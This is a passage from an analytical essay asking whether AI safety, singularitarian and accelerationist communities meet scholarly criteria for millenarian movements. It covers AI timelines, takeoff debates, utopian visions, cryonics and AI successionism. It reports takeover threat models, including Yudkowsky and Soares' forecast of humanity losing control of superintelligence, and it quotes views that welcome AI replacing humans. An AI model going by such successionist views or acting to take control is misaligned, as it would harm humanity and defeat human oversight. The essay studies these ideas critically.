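|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965 | A machine far cleverer than any person | More likely than not before the end of the twentieth century |
| Vinge, 1993 | Greater-than-human intelligence | Between 2005 and 2030 |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | Human-level AI; the singularity | 2029; 2045 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Machines better and cheaper at every task | 50% by 2047 |
| Mowshowitz, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 |
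| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually everything | 35–65% before 2028 |

Short timelines are also common outside the AI safety community. Kokotajlo and colleagues pointed out in April 2025 that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years. Company heads have an interest in making such predictions because they help raise money. Still, if the people who build a technology and the people who fear it give similar dates, those dates are weak evidence of whether either group resembles a sect.

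### Fast and slow takeoff

"Takeoff" is the AI community's word for the transition from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence, and its members have argued for years about how long it will take. Vinge expected an extremely fast one. People can solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection because they can test ideas in their heads. He thought that machines running such tests much faster still would leave human history just as far behind, "perhaps in the blink of an eye". He thought the triggering event might surprise even the researchers who caused it, and he could only guess what the world would look like a month or two later, or a day or two later.

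Today's version of the argument is more specific. AI research consists largely of writing code, choosing experiments and interpreting results, and AI can do more and more of each. Better AI therefore speeds up research, which produces better AI. Progress keeps accelerating if each round of improvement makes the next one easier by more than the remaining problems get harder, and if better software is enough without more chips. Lifland and colleagues cite a simple model by the researcher Tom Davidson which, on those assumptions, leads to superintelligence in about a year.

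Those who expect a slower takeoff argue that some steps won't speed up with the rest. A better algorithm is of little use until a company has trained a new model with it, which takes time and many chips. The AI Futures Project added this delay to its model in August 2026, which lowered the model's probability of a very fast takeoff. Brendan Halstead, one of its forecasters, also suspects that real research has bottlenecks that no simple model includes, so he set a six-month minimum for the takeoff in a quarter of his simulations. He also made an adjustment in the other direction, because he thinks AI's eventual help in designing and manufacturing chips makes a takeoff of more than five years quite unlikely.

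Critics outside the community go further. Mother Jones mentions their argument that recent gains have depended on huge increases in money and computing power, which may not continue. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a program can mark right or wrong. He compares them with OpenAI's data on its own staff's work, where the length of tasks AI could complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly between June and October than *AI 2027* had implied. His comparison is a good reason to distrust a takeoff date based on benchmark scores alone, though it doesn't rule out takeoff.

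Christiano used to be the best-known defender of a slow takeoff within the safety community. In 2018 he argued that the world economy would double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. At recent growth rates, a doubling takes more than twenty years, so his "slow" takeoff would still be the fastest economic change in history. Unlike Vinge, he expected people to see it coming. Christiano now expects very rapid progress very soon and, according to Mowshowitz, thinks AI systems might take over within six to twelve months. His timeline is much shorter than it was, but that doesn't by itself commit him to a takeoff without warning.

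A takeoff of the kind Christiano described in 2018 would be revolutionary in its results but would not count as sudden under Cohn's criterion, since the world would become steadily stranger for several years first. METR's finding partly supports both sides. It suggests that the feedback loop is working, which favours a fast takeoff, but also that the loop started gradually and that a visiting team could measure it. Ryan Greenblatt, another safety researcher, had expected AI to speed up progress by only 15 to 30 per cent this year, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The pace surprised him, though no sudden change had yet occurred.

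Kurzweil presents the singularity as the steep part of a curve that has been rising throughout history, so he is also a poor example of someone who expects sudden change. Crockford's comparison with postmillennialism fits him better than Cohn's definition does.

### Can a range of probabilities be imminent?

None of the AI Futures writers claims to know the date. In August 2026 Halstead gave a 60 per cent chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and 80 per cent by January 2035, assuming that nobody slowed development down. The remaining 20 per cent covered later dates and the possibility that it would never happen. A Taborite who expected God to destroy the world by February would probably not have allowed a one-in-five chance that it would last another fifteen years or more.

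*Millenarism* also covers movements that think the millennium is near but not immediate, so Talmon's criterion can include a forecast that puts most of its probability within the next few years. A forecast with a median of 2047 would not qualify unless "close at hand" includes events that many believers will not live to see. The median is therefore a reasonable test, as long as it is treated as an estimate and not a guarantee.

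Talmon also wrote that believers live in "tense expectation", and some members of the AI safety community do. Kokotajlo said he was scared, sad and angry when he announced the November revision. But unlike people who expect the change on a single date, those who hold a range of dates can prepare for all of them. The peasants who sold their property and fled to the five chosen towns in 1420 had no plan in case nothing happened, whereas Mowshowitz tells his readers that a plan is bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows, and equally bad if it fails when nothing decisive happens that year.

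### A date from prophecy and a date from a trend

The preachers of 1420 got their date from prophecy, and nothing that happened in Bohemia before February could have shown it to be wrong. Lifland's dates come from measurements that can change from month to month. For its August forecast the AI Futures Project used three: the length of programming task AI can complete, the revenue of the leading AI company, and "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up a software engineer. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so the forecasters assume that the amount above 1 doubles at regular intervals:

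months remaining = doubling time × log₂((final uplift − 1) ÷ (present uplift − 1))

Kokotajlo estimated a present uplift of 2, a final uplift of 20 for an automated coder, and a doubling time of five months. The amount above 1 must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028. He also thought that the present uplift might be as low as 1.04, which would move the date to the spring of 2030 if the other figures stayed the same. Anyone who disagrees with the date can say which number they would change.

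The calculation is less secure than it looks. All three measures gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident, but the authors admitted that their existing beliefs may have unconsciously biased their estimates. METR's report then gave figures from which the authors inferred an acceleration that the model, even with Kokotajlo's settings, had rated less than 4 per cent likely. Such a large miss within three months calls for more than new inputs, and the authors have begun to look for faults in the model itself.

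Movements that rely on prophecy also revise their dates, and in either direction. The comet that Veronica Lueken's followers in Queens feared could come sooner or later, depending on how much human sin angered God. Revision in both directions is therefore not enough to distinguish a forecast from a prophecy. The difference is whether outsiders can check the reason for the change. Only Lueken could consult the Virgin Mary, whereas Naam can compare *AI 2027* with OpenAI's records and argue that it is wrong. METR's redacted evidence falls between the two, since the public has to trust the few people who have seen it.

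Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) also checked their own AI 2027 scenario against events. In February, *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* found that measurable progress was running at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, and by August they had raised this to between 70 and 90 per cent. The movements Talmon described usually had to reckon with their predictions after the appointed day had passed, whereas Lifland and Kokotajlo published their first estimate when the scenario still had almost two years to run.

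This doesn't make their dates right. Vinge also reasoned from a measured trend, and the window he gave has only four years left. Failure doesn't necessarily end such hopes, whatever they are based on. *Millenarism* describes how radical millenarism in nineteenth-century Andalusia suffered repeated reversals for more than seventy years and still flared up about once a decade. A sceptic could describe the history of AI forecasting in much the same way, at least for the period before AI systems began writing their own code.

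### Three verdicts

The AI safety community meets the criterion in Talmon's sense, because its leading forecasters expect the decisive change within a few years and members in general seem to agree, though many would not pick 2027. It partly meets the criterion in Cohn's sense, because members disagree about whether the change will be sudden. The community has met the criterion only recently and could stop meeting it. In 2018 Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI was around 2070, according to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, and a community that shared that view would not have met the criterion. The criterion also concerns salvation, but the change these forecasters expect is mostly a danger.

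Singularitarians partly meet this criterion. Vinge expected a sudden change within a generation or so, whereas Kurzweil's singularity is nineteen years away and follows a long period of accelerating progress. A reader who focuses mainly on Kurzweil's 2029 date has reason to think the change is near, but Kurzweil placed the complete transformation much later.

Accelerationists fail this criterion, although the evidence about them is thin. They want the future to come faster, but they can want that without believing it is close. The founding *Notes* of e/acc look forward to a "technocapital singularity" but set no date for it, and treat it as the limit of a process under way since life began. Ozy Brennan reads Marc Andreessen as expecting a change about as large as the internet. The Indian Express lists Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, among those who rejected calls to slow AI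 development this autumn. This doesn't show whether he expects superintelligence soon, because people may oppose a slowdown because they think it is near and welcome or because they think it is far off.

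## Do they expect a total and final change, and is it to happen on earth?

Three of the scholarly criteria concern what life will be like after the expected change. Cohn requires that it be perfect, Talmon requires that salvation be final, and both require that it happen in this world. The best-known writers on AI's future describe enormous changes, but they hardly ever promise perfection, and some deny expecting it.

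### Perfection or improvement?

Some people who take AI seriously expect nothing millenarian from it. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI with electricity and the internet, which took decades to change how people live. They expect AI's effects to spread slowly even if laboratories progress quickly, because organisations need time to learn how to use a new tool. They also expect people to stay in control of AI. Their view fails Cohn's criterion, since electricity transformed the world without making it perfect and they give no reason to think AI will do better.

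Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, accepts many of the same obstacles but expects a much faster result. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he imagines "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", by which he means millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel prizewinner in most fields and works ten to a hundred times as fast as a person. Cells would still grow at their own pace and new drugs would still have to be tested on patients, so beyond a certain point more intelligence would not help. Amodei guesses that such an AI could make the most important discoveries in biology at least ten times faster, which would fit the next fifty to a hundred years of medical progress into five or ten.

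Amodei thinks this could prevent or treat nearly all natural infectious diseases, cut cancer deaths by 95 per cent or more, cure most mental illness and double the human lifespan to about 150 years. Crockford distinguishes "healthspanners", who want a longer healthy life and a quick death, from "immortalists", who want to live forever. Amodei mostly writes as a healthspanner, although he adds that by the time people reach 150, science may be able to keep them alive as long as they like.

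Amodei expects a great improvement, but not perfection. He guesses that after five to ten years perhaps half of the health benefits would have reached even the poorest countries. "It won't be a perfect world," he writes of the gap between rich and poor. He also sees no strong reason to think that AI favours peace or democracy, since it can help both sides in a conflict.

Ray Kurzweil expects far more change than Amodei. In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) estimated that the twenty-first century would bring roughly twenty thousand years of progress at the then-current rate, an average speedup of two hundred times, compared with Amodei's ten. He expected people to overcome the limits of their bodies and brains and to live as long as they wanted, which he distinguished from living forever. He thought that by the end of the century the non-biological part of human intelligence would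 be trillions of trillions of times more powerful than an unaided human mind.

Yet Kurzweil called this period "neither utopian nor dystopian". He expected people to solve age-old problems and create a few new ones, and warned that the singularity would also make them better at acting on their destructive inclinations. In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), he expects life on earth to be profoundly better by 2045 if people can deal with the dangers, but he thinks that failure would put human survival in question.

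Kurzweil's singularity is therefore total in Talmon's sense, which concerns how much changes, but not quite in Cohn's, which also concerns how good the result is. His disclaimer describes a real difference, though a critic might reply that anyone who promises an end to disease, ageing and scarcity has described a utopia, whatever he calls it. The Taborites thought that no sin would remain in their kingdom, whereas people in Kurzweil's future keep their faults and gain far more power to act on them.

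The philosopher Nick Bostrom comes closest to describing perfection, but he presents it as a supposition. His earlier book *Superintelligence* was about what might go wrong with AI, but in *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) asks readers to suppose that people develop superintelligence safely, govern it well and make good use of the wealth it creates. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, he considers most earlier utopias "shallow" because they still have scarcity and sickness, even though the government distributes goods fairly and everyone gets good care.

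Hammerton (2024), reviewing Bostrom's *Deep Utopia*, describes the society it imagines as beyond work and scarcity, and Agatonović (2025) describes it as one in which technology has resolved all human challenges. Bostrom thinks human nature would also become "entirely malleable", so people could redesign themselves and, in principle, remove the destructive inclinations that worry Kurzweil.

Cohn's criterion concerns what believers expect, whereas Bostrom's book is about what would follow if everything went well. According to Bayesian Investor's blog review *Deep Utopia* (2024), he is fairly cautious about endorsing particular features of a utopia. He is less cautious about the present. In a footnote attacking the wish to preserve nature, he imagines advanced visitors to earth who insist above all on protecting its ecosystem, predators included. This resembles the millenarian complaint that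 the whole existing order is bad, but it doesn't commit him to believing that a perfect world is coming.

In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen explicitly rejects utopia. One section is headed "Not Utopia, But Close Enough", and he lists Thomas More's *Utopia* among the enemies of his movement. He follows what the economist Thomas Sowell calls the "constrained vision", which he takes to mean accepting people as they are and leaving them free to choose. The Center for Growth and Opportunity's *Trolling the Intelligentsia with Optimism* notes that Andreessen says he doesn't believe in human perfectibility.

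Much of the manifesto sounds less restrained than this disclaimer. Andreessen believes technology can solve every material problem. He wants to drive intelligence and energy "to infinity", until all physical goods are as cheap as pencils and the population can grow to 50 billion or more. These claims are consistent with the disclaimer if only material wealth is unlimited, since people with everything they want can still be cruel or foolish. He therefore promises enormous improvement but not perfection. Unlike Bostrom, who allows that human nature could change, Andreessen treats it as fixed, and this difference matters most for Cohn's criterion.

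### Would history come to an end?

Andreessen's future clearly fails Talmon's criterion that salvation be final, because he expects growth to continue without end. He describes technology and markets as a machine that "never ends, but instead spirals continuously upward". He argues that human wants are infinite, so whenever people satisfy one want they discover another, and somebody has to work to meet it. Fortune (2023) called the manifesto above all a political and economic tract in defence of infinite growth.

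Andreessen also thinks people will always have jobs, because of comparative advantage. Even if an AI can both write software and answer letters better than any person, time it spends on letters is time it can't spend on software, so it may make economic sense to leave the letters to people. Amodei accepts this argument for the near future. In the long run, he thinks, AI will become so capable and cheap that the argument no longer applies, and society will have to organise its economy in a new way that nobody has yet described well.

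Bostrom starts from a world in which human labour is already obsolete, and asks what would then give life meaning. Hammerton calls this an "existentialist threat", as opposed to the existential threat in *Superintelligence*. Amodei is less troubled. He thinks meaning comes mostly from relationships, and he spends whole days trying to get better at video games or faster at cycling up a mountain without minding that other people are much better at both.

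Technology in *Deep Utopia* reaches something like a last stage. According to *New Book Summary*, a reader's newsletter, Bostrom uses "technological maturity" to mean a state in which people control nature almost as completely as possible and can also alter their own inner states, though some things remain impossible. Such a civilisation would have little left to invent. That is closer to Talmon's "ultimate" than anything in Amodei or Andreessen, but reaching the limits of technology would not by itself make its gains permanent.

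Amodei comes nearest to an end of history in his chapter on politics. He notes that the "End of History" Francis Fukuyama wrote about, with the final triumph of liberal democracy, has not happened yet. He hopes that a coalition of democracies could use a lead in AI to keep the upper hand in an "eternal 1991". But he considers the triumph of democracy "not guaranteed, perhaps not even likely", and expects it to require great sacrifice. Zvi Mowshowitz's *On The Adolescence of Technology* describes a later essay in which Amodei turns from the benefits of AI to its dangers.

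Kurzweil is harder to classify because he gives the universe a destiny but leaves the fate of human beings open. He divides the history of the universe into six epochs, each of which uses the previous epoch's way of processing information to create the next:

1. Atoms and molecules form, and their structure holds information.
2. Life begins, and DNA comes to store the information needed to build an organism.
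3. Animals evolve brains that recognise patterns.
4. Human beings combine abstract thought with the use of their thumbs to make technology.
5. People merge with their technology, which begins the singularity.
6. Intelligence spreads from earth and turns ordinary matter into what Kurzweil calls "computronium", matter that computes as densely as possible.

He describes the sixth epoch as "the ultimate destiny of the Singularity and of the universe". He expresses doubt only about its speed, because he doesn't know whether intelligence can get around the limit set by the speed of light. Neither he nor Hans Moravec describes a state of rest. In *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec likewise imagined a civilisation that keeps improving and extending itself as it turns lifeless matter into mind.

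Kurzweil wrote in 2005 that the singularity's "full story has not yet been written", and in 2024 that nobody can say with confidence what life will be like after it. This uncertainty weakens the comparison with the Taborites, who had a detailed picture of their kingdom and were certain that it would last. Someone who thinks the future beyond a certain point is unknowable has no good grounds for promising that nothing will go wrong after that point. Human extinction would be a total and final change, but it would not bring anyone salvation.

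### Minds in machines and people in space

Some of the hoped-for changes, such as uploading minds into machines, would happen neither in heaven nor on the earth people know. In *Mind Children*, Moravec imagined how a robot surgeon might upload the mind of a patient who stays awake. The surgeon measures a thin layer of the brain and writes a program that imitates it. The patient can press a button to try the program in place of the living tissue. Once he is satisfied, the surgeon removes that layer and goes on to the next, until the skull is empty and the patient is thinking inside a computer.

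If the whole brain were copied at once, the original patient would still be lying on the table, and he might not accept that a long life for the copy was a long life for him. Moravec's gradual method never leaves two complete people at the same time, but it doesn't prove that the mind in the computer is the same person. Kurzweil, who calls himself a "patternist", argues that the particles in his brain and body change within weeks while their pattern continues. If the pattern is the person, the material that carries it should not matter.

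Uploading meets Cohn's "terrestrial" criterion if the test is location, because the uploaded minds would run on a computer that stands in a building, uses electricity and could break down. Their experience looks more like heaven, since they could live without ageing bodies in any surroundings they chose. Kurzweil expects people after the singularity to make no distinction between physical and virtual reality. Location seems the better test, because the criterion concerns where salvation happens.

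The wider definitions differ. Catherine Wessinger accepts salvation on earth or in heaven, so neither uploading nor living in space would disqualify a group. Richard Landes requires the perfect world to exist "in the flesh, in history". An uploaded mind would exist in history but have no flesh, so his phrase, taken literally, excludes the future that Kurzweil and Moravec describe. He probably doesn't mean it so strictly, because he also counts UFO believers as millennialists.

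A space settlement, such as a city on Mars, would be "this-worldly" in Talmon's sense, since its people would live in the ordinary physical universe. That term usually amounts to the same thing as "terrestrial", but a city on Mars would be no more terrestrial than the spaceship of Heaven's Gate was. Unlike Heaven's Gate, Kurzweil and Andreessen don't expect anyone to have to abandon the earth. For both, the change begins on earth and then continues beyond it. Andreessen wants technology to "advance life both on Earth and in the stars", and Kurzweil expects intelligence to spread outwards after it has transformed life at home.

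Amodei mostly avoids these subjects. He thinks uploading is almost certainly possible in principle but unlikely within the five to ten years he discusses. He also complains that talk of uploaded minds and space exploration makes forecasts about AI sound like science fiction and puts most people off. His own examples include how longer, healthier lives might affect the finances of Social Security and Medicare, the American pension and health programmes.

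### How each community measures up

| Community | Total | Ultimate | This-worldly |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety | Partly meets | Fails | Meets |
| Singularitarians | Meet in Talmon's sense, partly meet in Cohn's | Partly meet | Meet in Talmon's sense, partly meet in Cohn's |
| Accelerationists | Fail | Fail | Meet |

The AI safety community partly meets the criterion of total change, because its members want very different things. Ozy Brennan describes some who expect AI either to kill everyone or to make them immortal, which is a radical hope but not one of a perfect world. MIRI, which campaigns to stop the development of superintelligence, is asking only for the danger to be removed. Bostrom and Amodei both have ties to the community, but neither shows that it expects a final state, because Bostrom describes a hypothetical world and Amodei describes an imperfect one. Members who do hope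 for a better world expect it to begin on earth.

Singularitarians come closest to meeting all three criteria. They would rate higher on perfection if Yudkowsky had promised endless life as a certainty in his *Singularitarian Principles*. Their rating on finality depends mainly on Kurzweil's sixth epoch, which concerns matter and intelligence more than human happiness. By Wessinger's looser standard, which requires an end to the unpleasant limits of human life, singularitarians expect a total change.

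The verdicts on accelerationists are based largely on Andreessen, who disclaims perfection and wants growth to continue forever. E/acc's founders do not describe a perfect society either. Both Andreessen and Amodei would meet Lerner's looser standard of "radical betterment", since cheap goods for everyone or a lifespan of 150 years would surely be a radical improvement. But that standard is too loose to distinguish a very optimistic forecast about medicine from the kingdom the Taborites expected.

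## Do they expect salvation, and for whom?

Cohn's definition of a millenarian movement and Wessinger's wider one both require belief in a collective salvation, so a group that expects only disaster meets neither. This is the hardest criterion for the AI safety community to meet, because its best-known book predicts that everyone will die.

### Extinction with nothing after it

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, is about superintelligence, the "it" of the title. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), their central prediction is that people who build superhuman AI will, by default, lose control of it. Part of their reasoning is that engineers make a language model by feeding it enormous amounts of text until it learns to predict the next word, and nobody understands the resulting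 mass of numbers the way engineers understand the parts of a television. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that nobody yet knows how to give a superintelligence the aims people want. They expect it to use up the earth's resources in pursuit of some other aim, and humanity to die in the process.

Yudkowsky and Soares are very confident of this. According to *The AI doomers are not making an argument. They're selling a worldview*, Yudkowsky has put the odds at 99.5 per cent and Soares puts them "above 95 percent". Soares objects to the word "risk", because nobody in a car heading for a cliff talks about "gravity risk". Their book's title is meant slightly less absolutely than it sounds. *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, a page on the book's website, compares the title to shouting "You'll die!" at a friend who is about to drink poison. A brilliant doctor might just save the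 friend, who would still be paralysed from the neck down. Yudkowsky and Soares think most of the unlikely outcomes in which people survive would also be bad.

Yudkowsky and Soares also deny that anything good would follow human extinction. *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?* reprints a 2023 parable in which Soares imagines a superintelligence that burns every human for fuel, strips the sun of its hydrogen and destroys the civilisations around other stars. It then fills galaxy after galaxy with elaborate puppet shows. Nobody watches them, since the AI never had feelings and has long since taken itself apart. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that extinction would leave "a vast and spreading wasteland", in answer to people who regard it as a noble sacrifice on the way to a better universe.

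The Taborite preachers of 1420 also predicted a general slaughter, but they named five towns where the faithful would escape it, and they thought it would prepare the earth for Christ's reign. Yudkowsky and Soares name no refuge, and the disaster they describe serves no purpose. *New Religious Movements* explains that people will put up with the stigma of an unpopular new religion if they think the world is about to end and only that religion can save them. MIRI's supporters have no such selfish reason to join, because they expect to die with everyone else if their campaign fails. Their forecast is therefore apocalyptic but not millenarian. Talmon remarks that catastrophe sometimes appears without redemption, but her own definition of millenarianism also requires salvation.

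### The hope for a very good future

Yet Yudkowsky and Soares also hope for a future that a critic could fairly call a paradise. In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, Yudkowsky writes that they both "dream of wonderful transhumanist futures" and would consider it a great tragedy if humanity never created minds smarter than its own. He thinks such an AI could cure the diseases of old age far sooner than people could alone. He also expects the sun to destroy the earth one day, and says that apart from superintelligence there is "literally nothing else our species can bet on" for settling other galaxies. On the book's website, he and Soares imagine humans or their descendants living alongside "fantastically beautiful and alien new civilizations". They don't want to fix that future in advance, and they say it would be dystopian to lock the world forever into this century's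 values.

AI safety groups see catastrophe and paradise as alternative outcomes. In Talmon's account of millenarianism, catastrophe is the stage that comes before paradise, so a believer who hears of war or famine can take comfort in it as a sign that the kingdom is near. Yudkowsky can take no such comfort from bad news about AI, because extinction would kill everyone who might have enjoyed the good future.

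That is a large difference from the historical movements, but it does not rule out meeting this criterion, because neither definition requires a catastrophe before salvation. Cohn's five features do not include a catastrophe, and Wessinger's progressive millennialists expect salvation without one. Someone who expected the good future soon could therefore meet the criterion, whatever they thought the alternative was.

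Yudkowsky and Soares do not expect salvation soon. They think people can reach the good future only if governments first stop the AI race and researchers then learn far more about how minds work. They write that humanity should build superintelligence "someday" but give no date.

An alignment researcher who expects superintelligence within five years, and gives her field an even chance of success, thinks the good future could come as soon as the disaster. Daniel Wojcik's term "avertive millennialism" fits her well, because the work that would prevent the disaster would also help bring about the good future. The halt that MIRI wants, by contrast, would prevent the disaster but leave the good future for later. The AI safety community includes both researchers like her and people who want a halt, and it is unclear how many there are of each.

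Some people in the industry hope only to survive, which is less than salvation. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, reports a conversation with someone who builds AI at a large company. He expected a superintelligence, with luck a benevolent one, to rule over humanity permanently. He did not prefer this outcome, but he thought it much better than his worst fear, that everyone might die. Teslo had been in San Francisco for three weeks and already found the attitude common. She calls the ruler he described an "AI God", which makes the idea sound religious, but the man himself seems to have been resigned to it, accepting a loss of freedom because he feared the alternative was death.

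### Would members fare better than other people?

In the classic cases the faithful are saved and outsiders are not. The safety community forecasts the same fate for its members and everyone else. Some people argue that superintelligence might cure those who are now dying of old age, so more of them would die if it were delayed. Yudkowsky replies that superintelligence "kills exactly the same people", along with everyone else. If his campaign succeeds, people who have called the community a cult, such as Marc Andreessen, will survive along with its members.

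Even groups that try to prevent a disaster for everyone may reserve some protection for their own members. Veronica Lueken's followers in Queens prayed for God to spare the world, but they also believed that crucifixes, rosaries and statues of saints would shield the faithful from whatever came. Yudkowsky and Soares recommend one kind of private rescue, though it would not protect anyone from a hostile superintelligence.

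Cryonics, or brain preservation, is meant to rescue people who die of ordinary causes. Yudkowsky uses it to argue for patience. He writes that an AI that could make people immortal could almost surely also restore someone from a well-preserved brain, so people who are dying now would still have their chance at immortality if humanity waited. But cryonics depends on preventing a superintelligence from killing the people who look after the bodies.

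Few people have signed up for cryonics. Alcor, one of the main providers, counts as members only those who have completed the legal and financial arrangements. At the end of 2021 it had 1,397 members and 189 "patients", its word for the dead people it stores. Cryonics Society's *FutureNews* later announced that membership had passed 1,500, and that Alcor credited the growth partly to its links with futurists such as Ray Kurzweil. The total for all providers is higher, because the Cryonics Institute in Michigan also stores people, but many members may have no connection with any AI community. A few people have acted on this hope, but membership figures don't measure what most singularitarians or rationalists expect.

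Cryonics does separate people, because if it works, only those who signed up with an organisation such as Alcor will be revived. But a contract and a fee, rather than belief, decide who is included. Someone who thinks the odds are poor can sign up as a gamble, while a sincere believer who never completes the paperwork will not be revived. The salvation it offers is therefore individual, even if some members also hope to wake in a world where everyone is saved.

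Critics suspect that the collective version would leave most people out as well. According to The Nation's *The "Merge" With AI Has Already Begun*, Sam Altman has signed up with a company called Nectome to have his brain uploaded when he dies. The article predicts that the rich will never share such a future, since wealthy technologists already live in gated communities and own bunkers, and it concludes that "the digital afterlife is not for the 99.9 percent". The prediction may prove right, but Cohn's criterion concerns what believers expect, not who would get access. Yudkowsky's *Singularitarian Principles* held out the possibility of endless life to every human being, without requiring belief in the singularity.

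### Who is saved if machines succeed humanity?

Some accelerationists look forward to a future that might contain no humans. In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, Beff Jezos and others call themselves "post-humanists". They think that consciousness and intelligence must move to non-biological substrates to spread to the stars. Astral Codex Ten's *Should The Future Be Human?* quotes an e/acc website that more bluntly professes "no affinity for biological humans or even the human mind structure".

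Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) calls these people "AI successionists" and describes a symposium they held in New York in September 2025. Its organiser, the market researcher Dan Faggella, compared consciousness to a flame and humanity to the torch that now carries it. If AI can carry the flame much further, he asked, shouldn't people let it? Over drinks afterwards, a researcher from a large AI company said he could accept human extinction because AI systems have learned from human writing, so in some sense the human spirit would live on. A biologist there hoped instead that people would merge with AI, but expected only "a select group of people" to make the transition.

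The biologist comes closer than anyone else quoted here to describing an elect, but he is only one anonymous guest. Vox does not say how he thought the group would be chosen, though the reporter suspects privilege would play a part. The AI researcher, by contrast, thought nobody at the table would be saved. Like an environmentalist who hopes only that the forests will recover without people, he does not meet Wessinger's definition.

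Richard Sutton, who pioneered the method of training AI through rewards, thinks people can decide for themselves which of these descriptions is correct. In September 2025 he gave the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel an argument that AI or augmented humans will inevitably take over:

1. No government or organisation can impose a single plan on the whole of humanity.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
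3. They will not stop at the human level.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

Sutton says it is "our choice" whether to regard these successors as part of humanity and take pride in them, or to be horrified. That choice could change how people feel about dying out, but it would not extend anyone's life. Patel objected that the Nazis were human too, and nobody would feel comfortable handing power to a future generation of Nazis just because they were family. Sutton agreed that change should be voluntary. Yet Yudkowsky and Soares quote him asking, on another occasion, whether it would be "so bad" if AI systems killed everyone.

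It also matters whether the successors would be conscious, since a universe without conscious beings could contain no salvation for anyone. The *Notes* dismiss the fear of "zombie" intelligences, which think but feel nothing, arguing that conscious minds would have an evolutionary advantage over them. The *Notes* give no evidence that feelings help a mind to capture energy, the only advantage that counts in their physics. Yudkowsky and Soares think a superintelligence would quite possibly feel nothing, and that even a conscious one would be unlikely to want to fill the universe with happy minds. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, can imagine stories that would put him on either side of the dispute. In the optimistic one, future AIs are a lot like people, only smarter.

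The statements are often vague. Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, accused Elon Musk of "speciesism" in 2015 because Musk did not want digital minds to take over. On 5 October 2026 Musk posted that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system. *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026) reports that many readers took Musk to mean that machines should replace people. He may have meant that, but he did not say in the post what should happen to the bootloader afterwards.

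Outright replacement seems to be a minority view. A *Wall Street Journal* essay, summarized in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, calls it a niche position with some influential supporters. Émile Torres, usually the harshest critic of these communities, largely agrees. In *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading* (2026), Torres writes that most of their members want posthumans to be "extensions of us", people who have merged with machines or uploaded their minds. Torres still calls this outlook "pro-extinctionist", because the biological species would give way to something else. But the distinction matters for salvation, because someone who uploads her mind and believes she has survived has been saved by her own standard, while someone who dies and leaves the universe to an AI has not.

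### Saints and enemies

*Millenarism* describes Talmon's division between saints and satans in the words of an ancient Jewish sect in the Judean desert, which wrote of a "war between the sons of light and the sons of darkness". AI communities sometimes speak of each other in similar terms. Vox reports that Andreessen listed e/acc thinkers among his "patron saints". Studio Dirt records the labels "decels", for people who want to slow technology down, and "safetycels", for those who put safety first. Zershaaneh Qureshi's summary of a podcast interview describes "doomer" as the lowest-status label in Silicon Valley.

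Members of the safety community can be harsher. Yudkowsky accuses people of "mustache-twirling villainy" if they would gamble with every child's life for a chance at their own immortality. In the comments on the LessWrong post *The memetics of AI successionism*, one reader drafted slogans against replacing people with AI, including "Satan was a flatterer too". Another saw no good argument against publicly telling successionists to "stop trying to murder our children, you sick freaks".

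But several readers in the same discussion were uneasy. After noticing a warning that the post would escalate the conflict with accelerationists, the reader who drafted the slogans said they felt "kinda bad" about supplying ammunition. Another warned that catchy phrases polarise people. A third complained that most people who study how ideas spread are looking for a scientific reason why their opponents are wrong.

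Some people also change camps or speak to the opposing one. Faggella invited Brad Carson, a former member of Congress who wants AI to remain a tool, to address the symposium, and called him "a brave man" for entering a room where most people disagreed with him. Yudkowsky was once an accelerationist. He and Soares address readers who are wary of "speciesism" as "fellow technophiles" and say that they, too, have longed for humanity to create new kinds of minds. Mindplex's *Sorry Mr. Yudkowsky, we'll build it and everything will be fine*, a reply to their book, partly agrees with them. It describes future AIs as grandchildren who will eventually replace humanity, but accepts that people living now should not suddenly die out.

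Partisans in ordinary politics also call each other villains, but Talmon's division gives the two sides different fates. The new world belongs to God's people, and the ungodly have no place in it. Yudkowsky, by contrast, gives his "villains" the same advice he gives altruists, which is to sign up for brain preservation. If it works, he expects them to wake up with everyone else.

### Collective salvation: the verdicts

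The AI safety community **partly meets** the criterion. The forecast in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* does not meet it, and neither does a campaign that asks only for a halt. Members who think aligned superintelligence is both near and reasonably likely do expect something like salvation, but for all of humanity, with no advantage for believers. Cohn's wording can include this, since the faithful would enjoy the new world along with everyone else. The expectation fits Talmon's account less well, because she thought there were always outsiders.

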